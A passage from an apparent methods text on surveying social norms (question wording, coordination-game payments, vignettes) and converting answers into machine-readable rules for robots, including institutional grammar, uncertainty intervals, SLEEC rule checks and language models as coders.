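Respondents may react to parts of a picture that the researcher considers irrelevant. Woods and colleagues knew from an earlier demonstration that the television in their mock living room drew people's attention, which could affect which direction they wanted the robot to come from. They therefore put the television on the left for half of the trials and on the right for the other half.

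Eifler and colleagues cite a 2004 study by Couper, Tourangeau and Kenyon in which adding a photograph to a survey question systematically changed the answers, because it clarified what the question meant. This helps if the picture shows what the researcher has in mind. But a photograph of a library with a café table in the corner could lead respondents to say that eating is allowed in libraries. Researchers can reduce this risk by showing half the respondents a version without the table.

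A single picture is also a poor sample of a category. Suppose average ratings of talking vary between libraries with a standard deviation of 1, and individual ratings of the same library vary with a standard deviation of 1.5. If 400 people rate one photograph, the margin of error for the average rating is 0.15 for that library but about 2 for libraries in general. If the same 400 people are spread over photographs of ten libraries, the margin for libraries in general falls to about 0.6. By this reasoning, the 1,000 images in MANNERS-DB are a large sample of social arrangements, but they cover only one living room.

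Written descriptions are useful when the researcher wants to know about each respondent's own setting, because they don't show a different one. Van Gelder and colleagues note that written scenarios are more flexible where a person's own friends or home could affect the answer. A nurse can answer a question about "your ward" from experience, but after watching a film of another ward, she might report what seems acceptable there.

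Staged scenes also reflect what the researcher already believes about the setting. Participants in Woods and colleagues' first study found the room too sterile and asked for more furniture, mess and activity. A more serious problem is that the actors' behavior can suggest the answer. Respondents may infer that whispering is required if everyone in a filmed library whispers, or that talking is fine if two people chat unnoticed. The Global Study's respondents tended to rate acts as more appropriate when they thought them more common, so this influence could be strong. Before using a staged scene, a researcher can ask people who know the setting what looks wrong in the scene, and can film a second version in which the actors behave differently.

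## Whether answers report the community's norm, a private opinion or a wish to look good

Showing everyone the same library ensures that they judge the same place, but it doesn't establish whose view they report. A visitor who says that eating there is wrong may be stating a rule that other visitors hold her to, giving her own opinion, or trying to sound considerate. Her answer is direct evidence of a norm only in the first case, because a norm is something people demand of one another.

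### The verb in the question

In the follow-up to their listing study, Malle and colleagues asked for prescriptions using three words, "should", "obligated" and "required", and found consistent patterns in the answers to all three. This doesn't show that the words brought out the same rules, since two sets of lists can be equally long and equally widely shared but contain different rules.

They also asked what people would want to do in each scene. Those answers overlapped with the prescriptions but were clearly distinct from them, so people who list norms are not simply listing things they want to do. Answers about what came to mind differed even more from the prescriptions.

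Wording probably matters more when respondents say yes or no to a fixed item than when they list norms freely. Someone may list pushing in her chair whether the researcher asks what she "should" do or what she is "required" to do. But if the researcher asks about the chair directly, she may agree that she should push it in and deny that she is required to.

The classic demonstration that a question's wording can change the answers is a 1940 American poll, which Donald Rugg reported the following year. Asked whether the United States should forbid public speeches against democracy, 46% of respondents said yes. Asked whether it should allow them, 62% of a comparable group said no. Forbidding something and not allowing it are logically the same, but "forbid" sounds harsher, so people with a mild objection to such speeches may be unwilling either to forbid or to allow them. Howard Schuman and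 Stanley Presser repeated the experiment in the 1970s and again found a large gap.

Rugg's respondents said what a government should do, whereas a library visitor reports a rule that already exists, so the gap between wordings may be smaller in a norm survey. Still, a researcher who asks what is "forbidden" in a library and "not allowed" in a clinic can't tell whether a difference in answers comes from the places or the words. In their recognition test, Malle and colleagues used two wordings for each kind of norm, including "not allowed" and "forbidden" for prohibitions, so at least the results don't rest on a single word.

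The word "allowed" can also mislead respondents by suggesting official rules. Libraries don't post signs against staring at other readers, so a visitor could truthfully say that she is allowed to stare and also that she is not supposed to.

### What you think and what people here think

"Do you think it is wrong to eat here?" elicits a personal normative belief, the respondent's own view of what people should do, while "Do most people here think it is wrong?" elicits a normative expectation, their belief about other people's views. The two questions can produce opposite results.

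Suppose a library has 100 regular visitors. Thirty of them object to eating there, but 80 believe that most of the others object. The personal question suggests that there is no norm, and the community question suggests a strong one. The community question better predicts what a newcomer will see, because visitors who expect disapproval will keep their sandwiches in their bags. If someone did take a sandwich out, most people wouldn't mind, as the personal question would predict.

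Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when members of a group wrongly believe that the others' private views differ from their own. In the 1990s, Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller found a case at Princeton, where students believed that other students were more comfortable with campus drinking than they were themselves. A survey that asked only about "students here" would have recorded more approval of drinking than the students actually felt.

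Asking both questions lets a designer distinguish four cases.

| Most visitors object | Most visitors think others object | Likely situation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | A shared norm |
| Yes | No | An objection that people keep to themselves |
| No | Yes | A rule that rests on a mistaken belief |
| No | No | No norm |

The researcher can put each question to a random half of the sample to avoid doubling the survey's length. The researcher also has to specify in the community question who "people here" are. Staff and visitors may disagree about food, and a respondent who isn't told which group to think about will choose one herself.

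### Paying people to match the most common answer

People have little reason to think hard about what strangers believe, so *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* (Krupka and Weber, 2013) introduced a method that gives them a reason to. Respondents read about a situation and rate how socially appropriate each possible action would be. The researcher then pays those who pick the most common rating. This is a coordination game because each respondent does best by choosing what the others choose. The method assumes that if a norm exists, strangers will see it as the obvious answer to coordinate on.

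Suppose a respondent privately considers a quiet phone call in a library "somewhat appropriate". She can earn 50 pence for matching the most common answer, so she guesses what that answer will be.

| Rating | Her estimate of the chance that it is the most common | Expected bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Very inappropriate | 25% | 12.5p |
| Somewhat inappropriate | 60% | 30p |
| Somewhat appropriate | 15% | 7.5p |
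| Very appropriate | 0% | 0p |

The respondent's best answer is "somewhat inappropriate", and giving her own opinion instead would cost her 22.5 pence on average. But researchers often pay for only one randomly chosen item. If she rates eleven actions, giving her own opinion on this one costs her only about 2 pence. The payment may therefore work mainly by making clear which question she is supposed to answer.

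The researcher can also specify the community by choosing whose answers participants are paid to match. In *When in Rome* (Krupka, Weber and colleagues, 2022), people born inside and outside the United States rated acts such as arriving late, in scenarios about tipping and punctuality, where norms are known to vary between countries. Some had to match another participant from the same university, and others a participant defined by place of birth. A hospital researcher could pay night nurses for matching the answers of other night nurses.

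Paying for the most common answer tends to hide disagreement. Suppose 55 of 100 people think an act is very inappropriate, the other 45 think it somewhat appropriate, and everyone knows this. All 100 should answer "very inappropriate" to earn the bonus, so the survey would show complete agreement in a community that is almost evenly split. An unpaid question about personal opinion would show the split.

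### When a language model decides for someone

Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, used the method to test whether people apply the same norms to a person and to a language model, such as ChatGPT, that chooses on a person's behalf. Their first experiment used the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum of money and the other must accept the result. They recruited a representative British sample and analyzed answers from 1,153 people. About half read that a participant would divide £10 with a stranger, and the rest read that the participant had delegated the decision to a language model. Everyone rated all eleven possible gifts, from £0 to £10, on a four-point scale coded from −1 to 1. They could earn £0.50 by matching the most common rating for one of the gifts.

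The equal split had the highest average rating in both groups. But for eight of the eleven gifts, those from £0 to £7, people rated the choice as less appropriate when the model made it than when a person did. The largest gap was 0.21, for a gift of £4, which is about a third of the 0.67 between neighboring points on the scale. Even the equal split scored 0.20 lower when the model chose it, which suggests that some respondents objected to the delegation itself.

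The second experiment, with 1,505 Americans, used the ultimatum game, in which one player can reject the other's offer and leave both with nothing. Respondents rated how appropriate it would be to reject each offer.

- If a model rejected offers on someone's behalf, the ratings were about the same as for a person who did so.
- If a model made the offer, rejecting more than half of the money became more appropriate, by 0.12 to 0.17.

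Niszczota and Antoniou conclude that people don't object to a model enforcing fairness for its user, but don't want it to be too generous at the user's expense.

The first experiment gives anyone collecting norms for a machine a reason to check ratings of human behavior before copying them. It is a controlled version of the porter question from the hospital, which was whether staff would mind if a person did the same thing.

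The ratings may mix respondents' own opinions with guesses about other people's, because the instructions asked respondents to answer as truthfully as possible, "based on your opinions", and then offered a bonus for identifying the most common answer. A respondent with a minority view couldn't do both. Both groups read the same instructions, so this probably doesn't explain the difference between them.

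### Whether payment removes the wish to look good

Social desirability bias is the tendency to give answers that make one look good. It is a serious problem in surveys of what people do, but it often matters less in a survey of norms because the respectable answer may be the norm itself. A man who falsely claims to return all his library books on time still shows that library users approve of doing so.

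Bias from wanting to look good matters when the norm people enforce differs from the one they would admit to. For example, nurses on a ward may expect one another not to report a colleague's small mistakes, but few would write that down for a researcher.

In principle, Krupka and Weber's method should help, because respondents who are paid to predict other people's answers gain nothing by looking virtuous. Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2014) collected ratings of dictator-game choices from dictators, recipients and people with no stake in the game, and found that the ratings hardly depended on the role. Dictators had a reason to excuse keeping the money and recipients had a reason to condemn it, so self-interest doesn't seem to have distorted the answers. All three groups may still have wanted to appear fair, and comparing them can't detect a bias they share.

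Researchers have also compared the paid method with ordinary questions about personal values in a representative survey of 1,501 Italians about gender roles. The paid answers were more conservative, and most respondents described their own values as more progressive than the norm they perceived. They may have wanted to look good. They may also have been sincere, if the norm really is more conservative than most people's views or if they misjudged their neighbors. Because the two methods use different questions, the gap between the answers can't measure the bias that comes from wanting to look good.

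Paying respondents to match each other's answers can't remove a bias that they expect each other to have. If each nurse assumes that the others will give the hospital's official answer, everyone gives that answer to earn the bonus.

A two-step method by Cristina Bicchieri and Erte Xiao has a similar weakness. Respondents first say, without payment, which action they personally think is most appropriate. In the second step, participants earn money for accurately predicting other people's answers to that question. Suppose 30 of 100 nurses think it is right to keep quiet about a colleague's mistake, but only 10 say so in the first step. A nurse who correctly guesses that 30 hold this view will miss the bonus, which will go to those who guess 10.

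Aycinena, Bogliacino and Kimbrough (2024), in *Measuring norms*, tested how much this bias threatens the two-step method. Their exploratory results suggest that the threat depends heavily on whether respondents in the first step are aware of a reason to misreport their views. They therefore advise researchers who study sensitive local norms to design the survey to minimize the bias. On the ward, collecting the first answers anonymously and keeping them from managers would probably help.

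### Comparing answers with conduct

A survey can be right about a norm that people break, so a gap between answers and conduct doesn't prove that the survey failed. Krupka and Weber account for such gaps with a simple model in which people care about both money and appropriateness. Suppose two people know the same norm, which gives keeping all of £10 a rating of −0.8 and splitting it equally a rating of 0.9. If one point of appropriateness is worth £4 to the first person, keeping everything is worth 10 − 0.8 × 4 = £6.80 to her and splitting is worth 5 + 0.9 × 4 = £8.60, so she splits the money. If a point is worth only £2 to the second person, the values are £8.40 and £6.80, so he keeps it all.

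With this model, the ratings predicted how behavior changed across several variants of the dictator game. The weight people gave to the norm and to the money was also fairly constant across experiments. This is good evidence that the ratings measure something that influences people, at least in laboratory games. However, the method may not be necessary for such predictions. In one comparison of ways to elicit norms, people's own beliefs predicted choices in simple dictator games better than the paid ratings did, and about half of the participants at first misunderstood the matching task.

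Norm ratings can also show the opposite pattern from behavior. Niszczota and Antoniou contrast their results with a 2025 study by Borthakur and colleagues, in which people played the ultimatum game against an AI. Those players were more likely to reject low offers from the AI than from a human, and less likely to reject high ones. Niszczota and Antoniou's participants rated rejecting a low offer as about equally appropriate whether it came from an AI or a human, and rejecting a high offer as more appropriate when it came from an AI. Niszczota and Antoniou suggest that the results differ partly because they measured norms instead of behavior, and partly because their game had one round and the other had several.

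Free-lists are even weaker predictors. In the dice game that Purzycki and colleagues ran at eight field sites, players who listed honesty or dishonesty were barely fairer to a distant stranger, if at all. A player who would otherwise give the stranger 14 of the 30 coins would give about 14.2 with one such mention. Believing that a god knows what people do went with a larger difference (an odds ratio of 1.25, with an interval from 1.03 to 1.53). If honesty matters to people as a shared norm, players should also be more honest where more of their neighbors list it. The estimated odds ratio was 1.30, but with only eight sites the interval ran from 0.51 to 3.59, so the study can't show whether they are.

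Purzycki and colleagues suggest that conduct guided by moral virtues may be too specific to particular situations for a game to bring it out. This is plausible, since a person who lists "honest" could be thinking of market traders, spouses or dice games, and the list doesn't show which. A norm tied to a setting might predict conduct there better than a general virtue does.

Surveys match conduct most closely when they use scenarios with varied details. Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015) compared survey answers with real votes in Swiss municipalities that once decided by secret ballot whether to grant immigrants citizenship. Voters received leaflets describing each applicant, so the researchers could estimate how much details such as country of origin had affected the votes. Survey respondents then judged invented applicants described by the same details, and the effects were similar.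 The best design, which showed two applicants side by side, came within about two percentage points of the real effects on average.

Few real decisions resemble a survey as closely as this vote, because the voters also read a short description and marked their choice in private. The match is therefore weak evidence that survey answers would predict behavior in a clinic waiting room, where people have to confront a loud caller in person.

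Petzold and Wolbring (2019) sent students an email about a scholarship that was apparently meant for someone else, varying whether the intended recipient had a German or an Arabic name and how much was at stake. Other students saw a picture of the email in a survey and said what they would do. The share who said they would act differed from the share who did, but the name and the stakes had similar relative effects in both groups. For a robot's designer, this suggests trusting a vignette survey more on which details matter than on how many people will comply. Eifler's comparison of vignettes with behavior at traffic lights supports the caution about compliance rates, because the vignettes sometimes overestimated the behavior and sometimes underestimated it.

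### When the reported norm is a bad one

Some ethicists who study robots object that even an accurate survey can produce a bad rule. In the past, a survey of some communities would have found wide agreement on norms that kept women out of public life and enforced racial segregation. A majority can also settle on a norm that harms a minority. If most people in an office expect visitors to uncover their faces at reception, a robot that enforces this expectation will offend Muslim women who wear a niqab.

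The usual reply is that elicitation only describes norms. A researcher who reports that a community disapproves of something hasn't endorsed the disapproval, just as a linguist who records an insult hasn't insulted anyone. An accurate record is also useful to people who want to change a norm, particularly if it shows that most members privately dislike that norm.

This reply defends the researcher but not a designer who copies the results into a robot, because the robot will act on the norm and may prolong it. If visitors hide their sandwiches only because each thinks the others object, a robot that asks them to put food away will seem to confirm that belief.

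A designer therefore has to decide separately which of the reported norms the robot should follow. The survey can help by reporting personal opinions next to beliefs about others, and by breaking the answers down by group, which makes it easy to spot a rule with 80% support overall but 10% among the people it restricts. The survey results don't determine how much weight that 10% should have. Workshops like those of Townsend and colleagues make such judgments explicit.

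## Coding answers into rules a machine can apply

A robot can't follow "be quiet" until someone has decided who must be quiet, where, how strictly and with what exceptions. Researchers disagree about which method leaves the fewest of these decisions to make. Those who favor ratings point out that ratings are already numbers, which a program can compare with a cutoff. Vignette researchers add that the weights they estimate also show how conditions affect a judgment. Those who favor free-lists and interviews respond that a single number for "talking in a library" leaves out details such as whispering or walking to the door. The simplest way to judge these claims is to convert some answers into rules.

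### Five answers from a library

Suppose a researcher asks five visitors for the rules of a library, and each gives one: "be quiet", "no talking", "whisper", "no phone calls unless you step outside" and "check out books". Two coders then turn the answers into entries.

Coders first split any answer that contains more than one norm, such as "be quiet and return your books". The phone answer has two clauses but only one norm, because stepping outside is the exception to the ban. Splitting it would turn "step outside" into a separate instruction to leave the building.

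Next, the coders merge paraphrases, working separately so they can compare results. Malle and colleagues had two assistants give one label to answers such as "read", "read a book" and "read books", and reported agreement above ".80%", presumably meaning 80%. Sarathy and colleagues were stricter and kept "listening" apart from "listening to music".

Percent agreement can overstate how consistently two coders group answers. Five answers form ten pairs, and for each pair a coder decides whether the two belong together. Suppose coder A puts "be quiet", "no talking" and "whisper" under one label, which joins three pairs, while coder B joins only "be quiet" and "no talking". They agree on eight of the ten pairs, or 80%. But most pairs are plainly different, so two coders who joined pairs at random at these rates would still agree on 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 66%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by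 dividing the improvement over chance by the largest possible improvement, which here gives (0.80 − 0.66)/(1 − 0.66) = 0.41. By convention, researchers call agreement substantial when kappa is at least 0.61. Coders who fall short discuss their disagreements and write each decision in a codebook, so that they code later answers like "whisper" the same way.

A careless coder might merge the first four answers into "be quiet" because they all concern noise. A robot given only that rule might shush people who are whispering, and it could not tell a caller that phone calls are fine outside. The merged rule would also appear to have 80% support, although no two visitors gave the same answer.

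Coders can also merge too little. If they keep "be quiet", "no talking" and "silence" apart, each may be mentioned by fewer respondents than the designer requires, even though nearly everyone wanted less noise. They can avoid both problems by giving each answer two labels, a narrow one for writing rules and a broad one for counting.

They then fill in the parts of a deontic statement. All five answers have the same role, a visitor.

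| Answer | Operator | Action | Conditions | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be quiet | Obliged | Keeping noise low | Inside the library | Not stated |
| No talking | Forbidden | Talking | Inside the library | Not stated |
| Whisper | Permitted | Talking in a whisper | Inside the library | Not stated |
| No phone calls unless you step outside | Forbidden | Talking on the phone | Inside the library | The visitor steps outside first |
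| Check out books | Obliged | Checking out a book | Before taking it home | Not stated |

Two of the operators are guesses. "Whisper" is phrased as an instruction, but the coders record it as a permission because nobody demands that a silent visitor start whispering. "Check out books" could also be a permission, since 47% of respondents listed it when Sarathy and colleagues asked what one is allowed to do in a library. The coders should therefore store each answer with the question that produced it.

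The second entry in the table also contradicts the third, because it forbids talking and the third permits whispering. The visitor who wrote "no talking" may have meant talking aloud, may have been thinking of a silent reading room, or may disagree with the visitor who wrote "whisper". The written answers don't show which, so the researcher should ask a new group whether visitors may whisper. If nearly all say yes, the coders can change the second entry to "talking above a whisper". If the group is divided, the rule has to record the disagreement.

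### Grading the rules

None of the five answers shows how strongly people hold the norm, but some respondents use words that indicate strength, and coders can rank these words using Malle's study. In his first experiment, people ranked "recommended" below "called for" and "expected", and put "mandatory" at the top, next to "required". On the final 1–11 scale, "encouraged" averages 6.31, "called for" 7.31 and "expected" 8.87.

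A coder who reads "you're expected to push your chair in" can therefore assign the fourth of the five grades. "Mandatory" belongs with "required" because the two are too close to be separate grades. "Recommended" isn't on the final scale, but its rank suggests it belongs between "encouraged" and "called for". Among words for permission, people heard slight discouragement in "tolerated" and slight encouragement in "permitted".

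If respondents don't use graded terms, the researcher can offer them. Malle and colleagues suggest putting these terms into the probes, so that people list what is "required" separately from what is "suggested".

A robot that weighs norms against each other needs numbers. Subtracting 1 from Malle's averages and dividing by 10 rescales them to run from 0 to 1, which gives 0.49 for "objectionable" and 0.63 for "unacceptable". This assumes that the steps between words are equal, and Malle says he doesn't know whether they are. The assumption could matter because Malle and colleagues suggest that a robot consult its supervisor before trading off norms whose force is below some cutoff, such as 0.5. Designers also have to check which scale a number comes from. In the 2019 paper by Malle and colleagues, 0.5 means "permitted", but on the scale from −1 to +1 that they adopted a year later, it means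 a moderate prescription.

### The institutional grammar

Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom published the institutional grammar in 1995 to make rules from different institutions comparable. Its five parts are attributes (who), deontic (may, must or must not), aim, conditions and "or else" (the penalty). A statement with attributes, an aim and conditions is a shared strategy. Adding a deontic makes it a norm, and adding a penalty as well makes it a rule. Christopher Frantz and Saba Siddiki later added the object and split the conditions into those that activate the statement and those that limit how people carry it out.

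| Part | Phone answer | Whisper answer |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes | Visitors | Visitors |
| Deontic | Must not | May |
| Aim | Make | Talk |
| Object | Phone calls | None |
| Activation condition | While inside the library | While inside the library |
| Execution constraint | None | In a whisper |
| Or else | None | None |

The split shows that "whisper" limits how one talks. Neither answer mentions a penalty, so both are norms in Crawford and Ostrom's sense, and the designer has no evidence that anyone would throw a caller out.

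The revised grammar also separates regulative statements, which guide behavior, from constitutive ones, which define things. Frantz counts definitions of actors, actions and venues as constitutive. Coder A assumed a constitutive statement, "Whispering counts as being quiet," when merging the two answers. If the coders write that assumption down, a librarian can object to it.

Programs can do some of this tagging, but the early ones suit laws better than survey answers. *MAIR* (2021), a project on AI regulations and strategies, extracted only attributes, aims, deontics and objects, and only from the main clauses of sentences with a modal verb such as "must". None of the five library answers has a modal verb, so the program would skip them all. It would also drop the exception from "Visitors must not make phone calls unless they step outside". *Entity Graph Extraction from Legal Acts* (2022)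 describes separate algorithms for regulative and constitutive statements and tests them on the 2003 UNESCO Convention. Constitutive statements and some parts of regulative ones remained difficult to tag.

The grammar is good for comparing and counting norms, but by itself it provides no way to decide which of two statements takes priority when both apply, or how confident a machine should be in either.

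### Rules with uncertainty intervals

Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle's *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts* shows how to calculate a norm's uncertainty interval from people's answers. The lower end of the interval is the weight of evidence for the norm, and 1 minus the upper end is the weight of evidence against it. The width of the interval is the weight that the evidence hasn't assigned to either side. The calculation uses Dempster–Shafer theory, a way of combining evidence that can represent ignorance separately from disagreement.

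The interval for a norm starts at [0, 1], before anyone has been asked about it. Each yes moves both ends toward 1 and each no moves both toward 0, by an amount the designer chooses. Suppose each answer moves them a thirtieth of the way. A first yes then gives [0.03, 1], and a first no gives [0, 0.97]. Every answer narrows the interval by a thirtieth of its width, so after 30 answers the width is (29/30)³⁰, or about 0.36.

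In the recognition test, 42% of respondents said that talking is permitted in the pictured library. If their answers arrive in a well-mixed order, the lower end of the interval will be about 0.42 × (1 − 0.36) = 0.27 and the upper end 0.27 + 0.36 = 0.63. Sarathy and colleagues report an interval of [0.27, 0.64], so they must have used a weight close to a thirtieth. A robot with this entry shouldn't assume that talking is fine and start a conversation, but it also has no good reason to silence anybody.

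An interval's width depends only on the number of answers and the weight on each, so it doesn't measure agreement. Everyone agreed that reading is permitted in the library, yet its interval, [0.63, 1.0], is almost exactly as wide as the one for talking. With 300 answers and the same weights, the interval for talking would shrink to almost nothing, but its position could still be off by about 0.13 either way because the most recent answers count most. A designer with a large sample should therefore lower the weight on each answer.

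A narrow interval can also be wrong because the evidence came from the wrong place. Sarathy and colleagues simulated a second agent that, near the doorway, was unsure whether it was in the library or in a boardroom, where everyone accepts talking. Its final interval for talking in the library was [0.57, 0.78], which is narrower than the first agent's and doesn't contain the true value of 0.42. The same could happen in a survey if some respondents are thinking of the library's meeting rooms.

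### One informant, treated as certain

In *What am I allowed to do here?*, Ayub and Wagner (2020) implemented this format on Pepper, a humanoid robot. They drove it to ten rooms at Penn State University, two of each of five kinds. In each room, Pepper asked up to three yes-or-no questions about whether randomly chosen actions were permitted there, and the experimenter typed the answers. The first time Pepper asked about an action in a given kind of room, a yes set the interval to [1, 1] and a no set it to [0, 0].

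| Action | Bathroom | Classroom | Library | Office | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talk loudly | [0, 0] | [0, 0] | [0, 0] | [0, 0] | [1, 1] |
| Talk quietly | [1, 1] | [0, 0.5] | [0, 0.5] | [1, 1] | [0.5, 1] |
| Be quiet | [1, 1] | [0, 0.5] | [0.5, 1] | [0, 0.5] | [1, 1] |
| Listen | [1, 1] | [1, 1] | Not asked | [1, 1] | [1, 1] |
| Watch through the camera | [0, 0] | Not asked | [1, 1] | Not asked | [1, 1] |
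| Walk | [1, 1] | Not asked | Not asked | [1, 1] | Not asked |

Eighteen of the 24 filled cells are completely certain. Pepper could ask at most 30 questions, and the six mixed cells must have taken at least two each, so every certain cell rests on a single answer. The limit also means that all six times Pepper asked about the same action in a second room of the same kind, the new answer contradicted an entry marked as certain. That is a bad record, although the experimenter based the answers on earlier norm studies, so the table doesn't measure how often real informants disagree.

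The order of the answers also matters. For talking quietly, Pepper heard no in the first library and yes in the second, which gave [0, 0.5]. The [0.5, 1] for being quiet evidently comes from a yes followed by a no. Each behavior got one yes and one no, but a robot would lean against talking quietly and toward being quiet. The gradual update worked out above gives roughly [0.03, 0.97] for two conflicting answers in either order.

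Ayub and Wagner state their assumption that the human's answers are correct. Relying on that assumption is risky for a robot that asks questions, and a designer who copies a rule from one interview makes the same mistake, however detailed the interview was.

### Rules with "unless", and automatic checks

The SLEEC rule language, whose elicitation workshops are described earlier, suits machines best because each rule ties a trigger to a response. A library robot's rule about phone calls might be "when VisitorOnPhone then SpeakToVisitor within 1 minute unless visitorLeaving". Capitalized names are events, and names that start with a lowercase letter are measures, which the robot can check at any moment. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* explains that an "unless" with no response of its own cancels the rule. If several "unless" conditions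 hold at once, the outermost one takes precedence.

Writing this rule exposes a gap in the survey. The visitors said what visitors may do, but none said whether a robot should speak to someone who breaks the rule, so the designer has to ask that separately.

Stacked exceptions need a fixed order because they can otherwise be translated into logic in two ways. One example is "no phone calls unless you step outside, unless it's an emergency". If all three parts are joined with "or", a caller who is outside without an emergency complies. If each exception is paired separately with the ban and both pairs must hold, the same caller breaks the rule. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* points out that these two formulas aren't equivalent, which is another reason to write the exceptions as an if–then–else chain.

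Once the rules are in this form, software can check them for problems. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that runs five such checks. The examples here are invented for the library.

| Check | Problem it detects | Library example |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuous conflict | Triggering a rule always breaks some rule | One rule requires the robot to speak to a caller within a minute, and another forbids it |
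| Situational conflict | Triggering a rule leads to a violation in some situations | The robot must speak to a caller, but must not speak during the silent hour, and a phone rings in that hour |
| Redundancy | Removing a rule changes nothing | A second rule gives the robot five minutes to speak to a caller, when the first already gives it one |
| Restrictiveness | The rules block something the robot should be able to do | A ban on speaking stops the robot from answering questions |
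| Insufficiency | The rules allow something undesirable | Nothing stops the robot from shushing people who whisper |

Situational conflicts are the hardest to spot by reading. The tool in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (2024) counts only feasible situations, meaning those in which the robot has broken no rule up to that point. In a health-monitoring case from *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026), a patient's new consent settings take effect while the system is tracking the patient outdoors. Continuing would violate the new consent, and stopping would violate the duty to monitor vital signs. *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (2024) recommends resolving conflicts before checking for restrictive or insufficient rules, since conflicting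 rules distort the results of those checks.

Kolyakov and colleagues had eight people, including an ethicist, a lawyer and a doctor, write rules for several systems. They produced 233 rules, and the checks found 40 problems, about one for every six rules. The eight worked directly in the rule language, with help. Rules coded from hundreds of strangers' answers would probably contain more conflicts.

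The checks compare rules with one another and with any concerns and purposes someone has entered, so they can't detect a rule that misrepresents the answers. If a coder has merged "whisper" into "be quiet", the rules may still be consistent. The best protection is to enter each permission that respondents gave as something the rules must leave possible. SLEEC rules state what a system must or must not do, so "visitors may whisper" doesn't fit naturally among them, but the restrictiveness check can use it.

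### Cutoffs on ratings and conditions from vignettes

Turning ratings into rules requires choosing a cutoff. Suppose that on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5, people in one country rate singing in a library at −2.0, eating at −0.3 and reading a newspaper at 2.0. With a cutoff of 0, eating is forbidden. But with a margin of error of about 0.4, typical for a single society in the Global Study, the true average for eating could be above or below 0.

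Two cutoffs are safer than one. The designer might forbid acts that score below −0.5, permit acts that score above 0.5, and have the robot ask a librarian about the rest. Widening the range between the cutoffs leads to fewer wrong rules but more interruptions for the librarian.

The average also does not show why an action falls in the gray zone. Eating would score −0.3 if everyone were mildly against it, but also if half of the respondents rated it −2 and the other half 1.4. In the second case the designer may have found two kinds of library, or two groups of users, and a single rule would be wrong for one of them. The designer can distinguish the cases by counting each rating below 0 as a no and computing an interval from the yes and no answers. The interval is close to 0 in the first case and around the middle in the second.

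Vignette weights convert into rules more completely. In the invented clinic survey, a cutoff of 4.5 turns the predicted ratings into the rule "when LoudCall then AskToLowerVoice unless (emergency and not othersWaiting)". With a cutoff of 3, only the loud chat in a full room is unacceptable, and the rule becomes "when LoudCall and othersWaiting then AskToLowerVoice unless emergency". Changing the cutoff moves the presence of other people from the exception to the trigger, and readers can't see that choice if the designer reports only the finished rule.

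So the vignette researchers have the stronger case on conditions and exceptions, as long as they varied the right details. Free-listed answers need the most work and leave most exceptions unstated, but a fixed matrix of acts that people can do anywhere would have missed "check out books". Interviews can supply every part of a rule at once, but the designer then needs other respondents to find out how far to trust the rule, as Pepper's table shows.

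### Language models as coders

Coding by hand is slow, so researchers now try using language models for it. The studies below used survey answers and other texts, not lists of norms, and their results are mixed.

*LLMs for Survey Text Analysis* (Bergmann, Gheorghiu and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.4 with human coders on 903 answers that PhD students gave to six open questions. The model proposed categories, assigned the answers to them, and then grouped the categories into themes. Agreement, measured by the adjusted Rand index, averaged 0.61 for the categories and 0.54 for the themes. For simple groupings, this index is the same as the kappa worked out above for pairs of answers.

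The scores behind this average range from 0.35 for a question about finances to 0.85 for "anything else". The two questions with the most answers had the lowest scores, and weighting each question by its number of answers lowers the average to about 0.56. Bergmann and colleagues describe the result as close to the human coders' own consistency of 0.68, but the 0.68 measures how well each coder's categories match the same coder's themes. Only one person coded each question, which Bergmann and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation, so the study can't show how often two people would have agreed. The coders also said that the model's categories reflected their own, but they were judging finished labels, and accepting a label is easier than coming up with the same one.

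How well a model codes answers depends on its prompt. In *Scaling Qualitative Analysis with Large Language Models* (2026), a model given coding instructions and a few examples reached a kappa of 0.49. This rose to 0.61 when the model also reasoned step by step and the researchers combined repeated runs. Without the instructions, the same additions lowered kappa from 0.43 to 0.38. One code had 93% agreement but a kappa of only 0.20, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 91% agreement. Exceptions in norm lists are likely to be rare codes of this kind, so a model could miss most of them and still have a high percentage of agreement.

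Several models can agree with each other and still be wrong, for example if they all drop the condition "unless you step outside" from an answer. *Structured AI Demonstrations and Student LLM Use in Engineering Mechanics* (2026) reports a median kappa of 0.88 between three models that coded students' answers separately, although all three gave the identical set of codes to only 445 of 756 answers (59%). The researchers stress that this shows the coding is reliable, not that it is valid against human judgment.

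The codebook needs a rule even for empty answers. *AIn't Nothing But a Survey?* (2025) tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Mistral NeMo, all now old models, on German answers about why people take part in surveys. Human coders had put replies such as "don't know" and "xxx" in the category "no reason", which may explain some of the models' errors. In a norm survey, "nothing" could mean that the place has no rules or that the respondent has given up, and the codebook has to distinguish the two. The paper concludes that off-the-shelf models aren't necessarily better than other computational methods, and that coding by models could give very different results from coding by humans. It also warns that a company-hosted model can change between survey waves.

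For norm lists, a cautious designer could let a model propose which answers to merge and have two people check the proposals. The checkers should read every answer that contains "unless", "except", "only" or "if" in full, because wrongly merging those answers does the most damage.

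## Datasets in which respondents write the rules in a fixed format

Coding free-text answers takes time and can lose details such as "unless you step outside". Some researchers avoid coding by paying online workers to write norms in a format a program can read. For one such dataset, Social Chemistry 101, workers read about an event and wrote rules relevant to it. For another, NormBank, they were given an act and wrote the circumstances that make it acceptable or not.

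### Rules of thumb about everyday events

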